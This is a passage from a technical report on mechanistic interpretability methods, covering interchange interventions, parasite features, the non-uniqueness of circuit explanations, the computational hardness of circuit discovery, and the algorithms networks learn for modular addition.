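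The MLP direction also had a much larger effect than the whole MLP. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping the parts add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. So swapping the rest of the MLP's activity must move the answer about 55 percentage points in the opposite direction. A learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state without being a purer version of the variable. In a film-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz learned a direction in the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Swapping it moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input.

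They trace most of this excess to the usual training objective for distributed alignment search, which rewards ever larger effects. When they changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. An excess does not prove that a direction is false, since intervening on the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small also had a larger effect than intervening on the whole state. A larger effect is also not stronger evidence that the network uses the direction.

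### Activity the network never produces

The swap in the three-unit network gave $h_2$ a value that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that interventions commonly create such abnormal states. They found departures from normal activity with three common methods, including distributed alignment search. For example, suppose a network's normal states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it lies about 1.41 from the centre.

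A departure is harmless if the rest of the network ignores it. It is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning some part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs but affects the output once the intervention switches it on. Grant and colleagues give an example with two classes of input, A and B, and a hidden unit that computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

This unit is 0 for every normal state of either class. A researcher tries to turn the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) into an A state by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit to 0.5 and makes the network answer A. The two units that normally produce that answer stay at 0.

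This may be fine for someone who only wants to control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the network normally recognises A. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by adding a training penalty that pulls swapped states towards normal states with the same variable values. In an experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty did this without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. But they stress that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways, and they had no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

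Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such methods by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and Liu and Chen switched them off after an intervention to see whether its success had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of how far the swapped state lies from normal states did worse than guessing at detecting this dependence. When a success that needed a planted pathway was compared with one that didn't, the measures gave the higher score to the one that needed it only 21% to 46% of the time.

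Looking at what happened after the swap worked better. Liu and Chen forced later units to stay within the range they have on normal inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. This method ranked the pairs correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. For the three larger models, it was correct 39% to 70% of the time when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal.

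In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for subject–verb agreement when the search had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Hidden pathways that this test can detect therefore seem rare in some models, but the test could easily miss abnormal combinations of values that are each within their normal range.

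### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that linear maps can produce a false match even without a dormant direction.

One thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. The model then gets an extra neuron that equals −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. Because this neuron has no outgoing connections, the model behaves exactly as before, so the neuron cannot be part of how it chooses verbs.

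Now suppose the model's signal for number is −0.5 for a singular subject, and any positive value produces a plural verb. "The man next to the counter" gives gender −1 and number −0.5, while "The woman next to the counter" gives +1 and −0.5. A researcher replaces the first sentence's sum of gender and number with the second sentence's sum and leaves the difference between the two signals unchanged. The sum rises by 2, so each signal rises by 1. This raises the number signal to 0.5, and the model writes "are". By this test, the model has a variable that makes verbs plural when the subject is a woman.

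Sutter and colleagues call the gender direction discriminative, because it separates the inputs, and the number direction steering, because it controls the output. A parasite feature is a false variable that links a discriminative direction to a steering direction even though the network handles them independently. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described is a special case. In general, the discriminative direction may be used in some other task, and the steering direction may be active on normal inputs. The swapped state can even resemble a state that other inputs normally produce, which makes the parasite feature harder to detect by looking for abnormal activity.

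Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can create such a match under three conditions:

1. Moving far enough along the steering direction, either way, determines the output.
2. The discriminative direction separates the two groups of inputs with a clear gap.
3. Each group is compact enough that a map can magnify the difference between groups until it changes the output, without magnifying the differences within a group so much that they also change it. The two directions must not be the same line.

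Suppose the groups are at least 2 units apart on the discriminative direction, and a swap between them must move the state by 4 units on the steering direction to be sure of changing the output. The map must then multiply differences by more than 2. The theorem counts a swap within a group as correct if the output stays the same. If members of the same group differ by at most 0.2 units, and moving the state by less than 0.5 units doesn't change the output, any factor below 2.5 meets this requirement. A factor between 2 and 2.5 therefore works for both kinds of swap. These conditions can all hold even if the network itself does not connect the two directions.

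Linear maps can do this because they can read a difference along one direction and write a larger difference along another. Rotations must read and write along the same direction and cannot magnify the difference. But Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. In the example, the groups would have to be more than 8 units apart instead of 2. Allowing only rotations therefore makes parasite features less likely but does not rule them out.

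### Gender, verbs and the missing carry

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real models. Their maps rotate the activity and then apply a linear map to just two of the new coordinates, so they are only slightly more flexible than rotations.

The first experiment tested whether subject gender could be made to control verb number in Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. All the subjects were singular. The proposed algorithm gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, which no competent speaker of English does. The maps still produced large shifts towards the predicted verbs on new sentences, and did so more consistently than rotations.

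The result also appeared in models other than Pythia. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best of these maps multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached about 12. Sutter and colleagues don't settle whether the rotations there also found parasite features. These figures measure changes in probability, so they don't show how often the model would have written the wrong verb.

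It is implausible that gender controls verb number, but very plausible that a model doing addition uses a carry. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4 to get 11, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens column, which gives 91. The sum 18 + 11 has no carry. If a model stores the carry as a variable, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

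Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, and a published benchmark had proposed that it uses an addition algorithm with a carry. A search using rotations failed to find the carry. A search using slightly more flexible maps found a direction that passed the intervention test, with the best results in layer 20. This success does not establish that the model has a carry variable that rotations are too simple to find.

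### Telling a real match from a false one

Sutter and colleagues checked the carry result in three ways. First, they plotted its geometry, which was possible because their map had singled out two coordinates. They moved test prompts to points across this plane and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary number agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the carry task, sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. Both groups lay in an area where the intervention left the answer unchanged.

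Copying both coordinates from a donor should therefore have no effect, since it would only move a prompt within this area. Copying a single coordinate changes the answer because it puts the prompt where prompts from neither group normally fall. The gender task had the same geometry. This pattern is good evidence of a false match, but its absence would not prove that a match is real, because the two directions in a parasite feature need not be perpendicular.

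Sutter and colleagues next deleted the two-dimensional subspace from the residual stream in layer 20 and ran the rest of the model. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 require a carry, so a model that stopped carrying would get nearly half of the sums wrong if the digits were random. The small drop is strong evidence that the model does not depend on this subspace for the carry.

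If removing a subspace has no effect, that doesn't prove the model never uses it, because later components can compensate for the loss, as the Backup Name Movers do in GPT-2 small. Removal couldn't help with the gender task, because the model never makes verbs agree with gender and so has no such ability to lose. Even if the carry match is false, Llama may still have a real carry variable, perhaps one that it encodes non-linearly.

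The control tasks are the most informative check here because they show how easily the method succeeds when there is nothing to find. Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map so that swapping carry and no carry would change the answer by a chosen number from 1 to 9. For a change of 7, the swap should turn 91 into 84, which has nothing to do with carrying. The maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number.

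They also made the topic of a review control its sentiment. The model classified sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The map linked entertainment with positive sentiment and food with negative, so swapping in the topic from a sentence about breakfast should make "negative" more likely, even though both sentences are positive. On new sentences, swaps between topics multiplied the odds of the answer the map predicted by about 37. This match was less clean, because swaps within a topic also shifted the answer.

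A successful control removes most of the reason to believe the carry match, although it does not prove the match false. The match would be much better evidence if the same kind of map could turn 91 into 81 but not into 84.

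## Whether the evidence singles out one circuit and one algorithm

More than one match between a network and an algorithm can pass every control. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for each parameter. Méloux and colleagues call an explanation of a network's behaviour identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria researchers use. Researchers seldom state that they assume a unique explanation, but they often write about discovering "the circuit" for a task. The question here is about rival explanations of a single network, unlike degeneracy in lobsters, where different animals produce the same rhythm with different circuits.

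### Two ways to search

Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. They first look for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, and judge it by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the part and the whole network give different answers. Then they work out what each unit in the circuit computes. Their interpretation should be consistent, meaning that the value it assigns to a unit's activity always matches the result of applying the proposed operation to the values of the units feeding it.

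Others start with an algorithm and look for where its variables might be in the network, as in distributed alignment search. They judge the result by interchange-intervention accuracy. There is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test, so researchers usually propose a few by hand.

Either search could produce more than one answer. Several circuits might have zero error, and one circuit might have several consistent interpretations. Several algorithms might score perfectly under interchange interventions, and one algorithm might do so in several parts of the network.

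### Every circuit in a small network

A language model has too many possible circuits and algorithms to check them all, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

They first ran every possible circuit with all other units and connections deleted, and kept those that made no mistakes. Then they searched each of these circuits layer by layer for logic gates that fitted the units' activity. This meant choosing a threshold for each unit, above which its activity counts as 1. Whenever more than one threshold or gate fitted, they counted each as a separate reading of the circuit.

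The 85 perfect XOR circuits mentioned earlier come from this network and had an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 in total. The other strategy started with two formulas for XOR and tested placing their intermediate variables on every possible set of hidden units. Under interchange interventions, 159 placements scored perfectly, including some for each formula.

They then trained many more networks on various logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to about 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The true number of readings is higher, because they tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

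Imperfect training does not explain these numbers. Training the networks to a much lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

### Rivals and redundant variants

Many of these explanations barely differ from one another. A perfect circuit does not have to be minimal, so a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two explanations.

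Many readings are also nearly the same. For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. On the four possible inputs, these readings give the units only six different sets of values. For example, in two of the readings, one unit in the last hidden layer holds $E$, which is 1 when the inputs are equal, and the other holds $N$, which is 1 unless both inputs are on. The output is "not $E$" in one reading and "$N$ and not $E$" in the other. These two formulas give the same result on all four inputs, because $E$ and $N$ are never both 0.

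An interchange intervention could distinguish these two readings. On the input 0,1, $E$ is 0 and $N$ is 1. If we replace $N$ with its value on the input 1,1, $E$ and $N$ are both 0, so one reading predicts an output of 1 and the other an output of 0. The consistency test can't detect this difference because it uses only activity that normal inputs produce, and no normal input makes both 0. For the same reason, we might learn little from the intervention about how the network normally works.

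The six sets of values differ only in where the thresholds are. Each of the two units in the circuit's first hidden layer has three levels of activity, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are on. A unit's value means "not both" with one threshold and "neither" with another. Both readings are correct, but each merges two of the three levels. The ambiguity arises because every variable has to be 0 or 1.

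The search for algorithms in this network found far fewer candidates. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four fitted, with 12 placements between them. One is the cancelling formula from the start of this report, (A or B) and not (A and B). The second is the same formula on the same units, with some of the 0s and 1s exchanged. The other two add a needless second check that at least one input is on. Here the interventions excluded the most obvious rival, the two-case formula (A and not B) or (B and not A).

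This network is more typical than the one with 159 placements, since networks in the study's basic set-up averaged 2.7 formulas and about 10 placements. The cancelling formula still has no unique location in it, because either of two units can stand for "A or B". Méloux and colleagues also don't sort the hundreds of thousands of readings in wider networks into rival explanations and variants of the same one. We can therefore conclude from the headline numbers that the criteria are too permissive, but not how many substantially different explanations remain.

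Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, where the circuit with 24 readings was already among the twelve sparsest of 59. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. The sparsest circuit can also be misleading, because it omits any duplicate that the network uses. Choosing it would exclude the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small from an account of how the model copes with damage.

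### More tasks and larger networks

Networks that do more than one thing have less spare capacity, which might leave fewer possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, then showed no clear change. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which may reduce the number of explanations, but they are also far wider than these networks, which probably increases it.

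They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and a single output. They split the network at the first three-unit layer and searched the part after the split, which had 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be joined to the whole of the earlier part to make a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network must have at least 3,209.

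Méloux and colleagues conclude that the problem seems to persist at larger scale. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because the part they searched is about as small as the XOR network, and the 3,209 circuits can be identical everywhere else. They acknowledge that transformers may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. For circuits, at least, this seems reasonable, since backup components and self-repair show that language models contain plenty of redundancy.

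### What circuit questions cost to answer

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads. That is too many to test individually, but a clever method might find the right set without trying them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that even basic questions about circuits can remain hard when every weight is visible and every unit can be changed. Many researchers expect this access to make artificial networks easier to understand than brains.

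Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for every problem in a large class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP.

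The proof starts from an NP-hard problem called clique, which asks whether a group of people includes $k$ who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn the group into a network with an input unit, an output unit, a unit for each person, and a unit for each pair who know each other. A pair's unit switches on only if the units for both people are on. The output switches on only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ pair units are on, which is the number of pairs among $k$ people. If there are $k$ people who all know one another, the smallest circuit that keeps the output on has

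$$k + \frac{k(k-1)}{2} + 2$$

units. For $k = 3$, that is three people, three pairs, the input and the output, or eight units. If no three people all know one another, any three pairs involve at least four people, so the smallest circuit has at least nine. A fast way to find the smallest circuit would therefore also be a fast way to solve the clique problem.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extends the analysis to many other questions about multi-layer perceptrons. The table assumes that P ≠ NP.

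| Question | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the output by itself? | Intractable | Intractable, and probably harder |
| Is there a set of at most a given size whose removal changes the output? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Is there a set of at most a given size that gives the donor's output when swapped in? | Intractable | Intractable |
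| How many sufficient circuits of at most a given size are there? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one known unit that it cannot lose? | Feasible | Unknown |
| Which units are active on one set of inputs and not on another? | Feasible | Unknown |

Counting circuits is closely related to identifiability. Méloux and colleagues could count them because their networks were tiny, but no efficient method can do it in general. The difference between the columns also matters, because a circuit that reproduces the output on a test set may fail on other inputs, and finding one that works on all inputs appears to be a harder kind of problem. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful in one experiment often turn out not to be.

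Approximation doesn't help much. If the conjectures hold, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't help either, because the network in the clique proof has only four layers, with one input, one output, and connection weights that are all 0 or 1.

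The feasible goal is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which still produces the behaviour and contains at least one unit it needs to do so. It may also contain many unnecessary units. One way to find such a circuit is to delete units one by one until the behaviour fails, then restore the last unit deleted. This takes at most one run per unit for each input, but the resulting circuit depends on the order of deletion. If either of two duplicate units is enough, the search keeps whichever it tries to delete last.

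A popular automatic method by Conmy and colleagues similarly tests one component at a time and removes it if this does little damage. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the method succeeds when a quasi-minimal circuit is good enough. They think this also explains why its circuits can include unnecessary parts and its results vary with the task and settings.

Researchers can also test for backups efficiently if they have a short list of candidate units. Ten units have 1,024 possible subsets, so researchers can remove each subset and check whether the behaviour persists. They can translate the intractable questions about given inputs, in the first three rows of the table, into logical satisfiability problems, which existing software often handles well in practice.

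All the hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have some structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this. Redundancy is one structure that could help, because a search is more likely to find a working circuit if there are many, but it would also make it harder to single out one circuit from the evidence.

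### A conjecture refuted in 2026

These proofs rely on unproven conjectures about computational difficulty, and a well-known conjecture of this kind turned out to be false in October 2026. Most of the proofs assume only P ≠ NP. The results that hold depth and similar quantities fixed need another conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. It implies that no algorithm can find a clique of size $k$ among $n$ people in at most $f(k)\,n^c$ steps, where $f$ may grow arbitrarily fast and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $k$. The results on algorithms that are allowed occasional errors also rely on other conjectures, which Adolfi and colleagues take from earlier work by Wareham.

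The refuted conjecture is the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula with $n$ variables can be true, and ETH held that every algorithm for it needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. *ETH and SETH lower bounds* (Pilipczuk, 2017) explains that researchers wanted this stronger assumption because P ≠ NP is too weak to show how slow the best algorithm must be. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a proof that ETH is false, and that Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler proof.

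The main circuit results still hold, but one of their assumptions, FPT ≠ W[1], has lost some support. That support came from ETH, which implies that no algorithm can find a clique of size $k$ in $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$ steps, where $o(k)$ is any exponent that grows more slowly than $k$. A constant exponent does, so ETH also implies FPT ≠ W[1]. This argument no longer works, although FPT ≠ W[1] may still be true.

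The new algorithm for 3-SAT does not threaten P ≠ NP. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

This grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for any positive $c$, but faster than any polynomial. For a million variables, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, so the slower growth is unlikely to make large circuit searches practical.

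### Whether one explanation is needed

Some philosophers of science accept several explanations of one phenomenon, especially if they serve different purposes or describe different levels. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude harmless cases by holding the purpose and the type of simplification fixed, but some remain. The cancelling formula and its rewritten version resemble the two formulations of mechanics, so accepting both is harmless. But a swap between 1,0 and 0,1 can distinguish the cancelling formula from the two-case formula, so accepting both for one network would mean giving up on a question that an experiment can answer.

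On a more practical view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues find this view in Wu and colleagues' defence of distributed alignment search. They think the dispute between Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues is resolved once each side states its aims. That seems to leave part of the dispute unresolved, since the two sides also disagreed about how much control the direction in GPT-2's MLP gave.

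Practical aims can also require knowledge of other sufficient circuits. If someone wants to disable a dangerous behaviour, removing one circuit that is sufficient for it may achieve nothing, because another may take over. To make sure the behaviour is disabled, they need to remove a set of units that overlaps every sufficient circuit, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small such set is intractable in general. By contrast, someone who only wants a smaller program that gives the same answers can use any sufficient circuit.

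Those who think uniqueness matters can tighten the criteria. They could require an explanation to account for all of the network's states. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction requires this, but interchange-intervention accuracy does not enforce it. They could also require causal evidence for leaving a component out. These requirements should eliminate circuits that work in isolation but omit a duplicate that affects the whole network. But they can't guarantee a unique algorithm without limits on the alignment map, because Sutter and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible map can match a network to almost any algorithm.

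Vilas and colleagues, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, would rather combine several kinds of evidence than perfect a single score. Borrowing from cognitive neuroscience, they call for explanations at several levels and explicit tests of hypotheses. An explanation becomes more credible if it passes many different tests, which is sensible as long as the tests can exclude different rival explanations. Additional normal inputs would not help decide between the two readings that disagree about "not $E$", but a single swap could.

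Researchers may also not need to identify the whole explanation. In the network with 12 perfect placements, all 12 assign "A and B", or its negation, to the same unit. They differ in which unit holds "A or B" and whether there is a redundant check, but a researcher doesn't have to settle those questions to claim only that the "A and B" unit records whether both inputs are on. In a large network, nobody can list every placement that passes, but a researcher can search for one that puts the variable somewhere else, and should withdraw the claim if that placement passes the same tests.

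## How the choice of units and level changes the algorithm found

The rival explanations of the XOR networks all used the same units and gave each unit the value 0 or 1. Researchers can also disagree about an algorithm because they describe the network in different units or in different amounts of detail. Addition modulo $n$ is the best case for studying such disagreements, because the networks are small enough to read every weight and try every input, and mathematicians understand the task completely. Even so, researchers since 2023 have given several accounts of how networks do it.

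### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo $n$ keeps only the remainder after division by $n$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. We can place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where

$$w = \frac{2\pi k}{n}$$

and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. With $n = 12$ and $k = 1$, this is an ordinary clock face. With $k = 5$, consecutive numbers are five hours apart.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs early on, but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could add the others. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned an algorithm now known as the clock:

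1. Represent $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$.
2. Add the angles with trigonometric identities such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 when $c$ is right.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones, because the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer always scores $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores, which helps because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another.

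Much of the evidence came from interventions. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activity with the formula's values, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The scores in step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the network's output.

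This is strong evidence for the circles, the five frequencies and the form of the output. It is weaker evidence for step 2, because a network could produce similar scores without adding the angles first.

### Averaging instead of adding angles

Step 2 requires the network to multiply quantities that depend on $a$ by quantities that depend on $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies information by weights that depend on the input. To see what happens without such weights, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two transformers to add modulo 59. Model A had fixed, uniform attention, and Model B had ordinary attention.

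They concluded that Model A averages the positions of $a$ and $b$ on the circle. The average is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5, 2 + 6 and 1 + 7 all add to 8. The clock algorithm sends all four to the same point, 8 o'clock. If the two positions in each pair are averaged, the results lie along a line from the centre towards 4 o'clock, at distances of 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0 from the centre. The average for 9 + 11, which also equals 8, lies on the same line but on the other side of the centre. The network therefore has to treat both ends of the line alike, which it can do by taking absolute values. This needs no multiplication, since $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm the pizza because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc.

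The algorithms give different scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\quad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

In the pizza algorithm, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are on the circle. If they are on opposite sides, the score is 0. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the averages for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both lie at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. A network using the pizza algorithm needs other frequencies to get such pairs right.

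Zhong and colleagues tested this by leaving Model A only one of its circles. Its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of $a-b$. With three circles it reached 91.4%. Model B reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on $a-b$. For one of Model A's circles, the pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the scores. The clock formula, which is wrong for Model A, still explained 75.4%, so a wrong explanation can score fairly high on this measure, as it can on interchange-intervention accuracy.

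Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp transition from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention increased. But this classification doesn't cover networks that place numbers on shapes other than circles, and only 34% of their one-layer transformers used circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which they left for future study.

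### Matrices or cosets

Other researchers disagreed about how far the clock algorithm extends beyond addition. Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them that meets certain conditions. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining $a$ with $b$ means doing $b$ and then $a$.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks represent each element $g$ by a matrix $\rho(g)$, chosen so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The score of an answer $c$ is then

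$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when $c$ is right. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the clock is a special case.

In a network trained on rearrangements of five objects, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Removing the product $\rho(a)\rho(b)$ for the more important family raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

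In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined networks trained on rearrangements and concluded instead that the networks use cosets. One coset contains all the rearrangements that move object 4 to place 2. Suppose $b$ is in this coset and $a$ moves whatever is in place 2 to place 5. Applying $b$ and then $a$ moves object 4 to place 5, which leaves only 24 of the 120 possible answers. A few more facts of this kind would identify the answer without multiplying any matrices.

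These accounts are more similar than they sound. The more important family of matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' network is a reduced form of the permutation matrices. A permutation matrix has a 1 in row 5, column 4 exactly when the rearrangement moves object 4 to place 5. The rearrangements that do this form a coset, so a neuron that detects the coset also looks like a neuron that holds that entry of the matrix. Deleting the matrix product would also damage a coset circuit, so neither the explained variance nor the ablation can rule one out.

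The product accounted for only 11% of the variance in the neurons assigned to that family, while separate terms for $a$ and $b$ accounted for 77%. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the network's output relies on the 11%. The matrix formula may therefore be a good description of what the output layer uses but not of how the neurons produce it.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, which also involves a kind of coset. The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to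 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each of these lists is a coset, and 10 is the only number in both.

This doesn't work for 59, which is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that a neuron treats as nearly the same. For a neuron with frequency $f$, they define a step size

$$d = \left(\frac{f}{g}\right)^{-1} \bmod \frac{n}{g}, \qquad g = \gcd(f,n)$$

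The inverse of a number is whatever multiplies it to leave a remainder of 1. An approximate coset is a set of numbers spaced $d$ apart:

$$\{c-k_1d,\ \ldots,\ c-d,\ c,\ c+d,\ \ldots,\ c+k_2d\}$$

Take $n = 59$ and $f = 15$. Their greatest common divisor is 1, and 15 × 4 = 60 leaves a remainder of 1, so $d = 4$. The wave $\cos(2\pi \cdot 15x/59)$ has these values:

| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
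|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.00 | −0.03 | −1.00 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A neuron that follows this wave responds almost identically to 0, 4, 8 and 12, but in opposite ways to 0 and 2. The wave is positive for the 29 numbers within 14 steps of 0 on the circle. The three circles in Zhong and colleagues' Model A had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. The last is the circle in this example run in reverse, since 44 = 59 − 15.

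To add, a neuron needs a preferred value for each input, $s_A$ and $s_B$. In McCracken and colleagues' model, its input and its support for an answer $c$ are

$$\cos(w(a-s_A))+\cos(w(b-s_B)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos(w(c-s_A-s_B))$$

where $w = 2\pi f/n$ and the support is multiplied by some constant. Suppose $s_A = 10$ and $s_B = 20$, and the network has to add 14 and 28. These inputs are one and two steps of 4 from the preferred values, so the neuron's input is 0.99 + 0.98 = 1.97 out of a possible 2. It gives full support to the answer 30. The right answer, 42, is three steps from 30 and gets 0.95 of that support, while 31 gets almost none. The neuron has narrowed the answer down to an approximate coset.

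Neurons with other preferred values can correct the bias towards 30, but with frequency 15 alone, a wrong answer still scores 0.994, compared with 1 for the right answer. Adding the clock scores for Model A's three frequencies with equal weights gives the right answer 3 and the best wrong answer 1.94.

McCracken and colleagues worked out how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random, then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, provided that

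$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, five frequencies are enough for $n = 59$ and nine for $n = 5{,}900$, so the number grows with the logarithm of $n$. In transformers of both kinds and multi-layer perceptrons, trained with values of $n$ that covered several orders of magnitude, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

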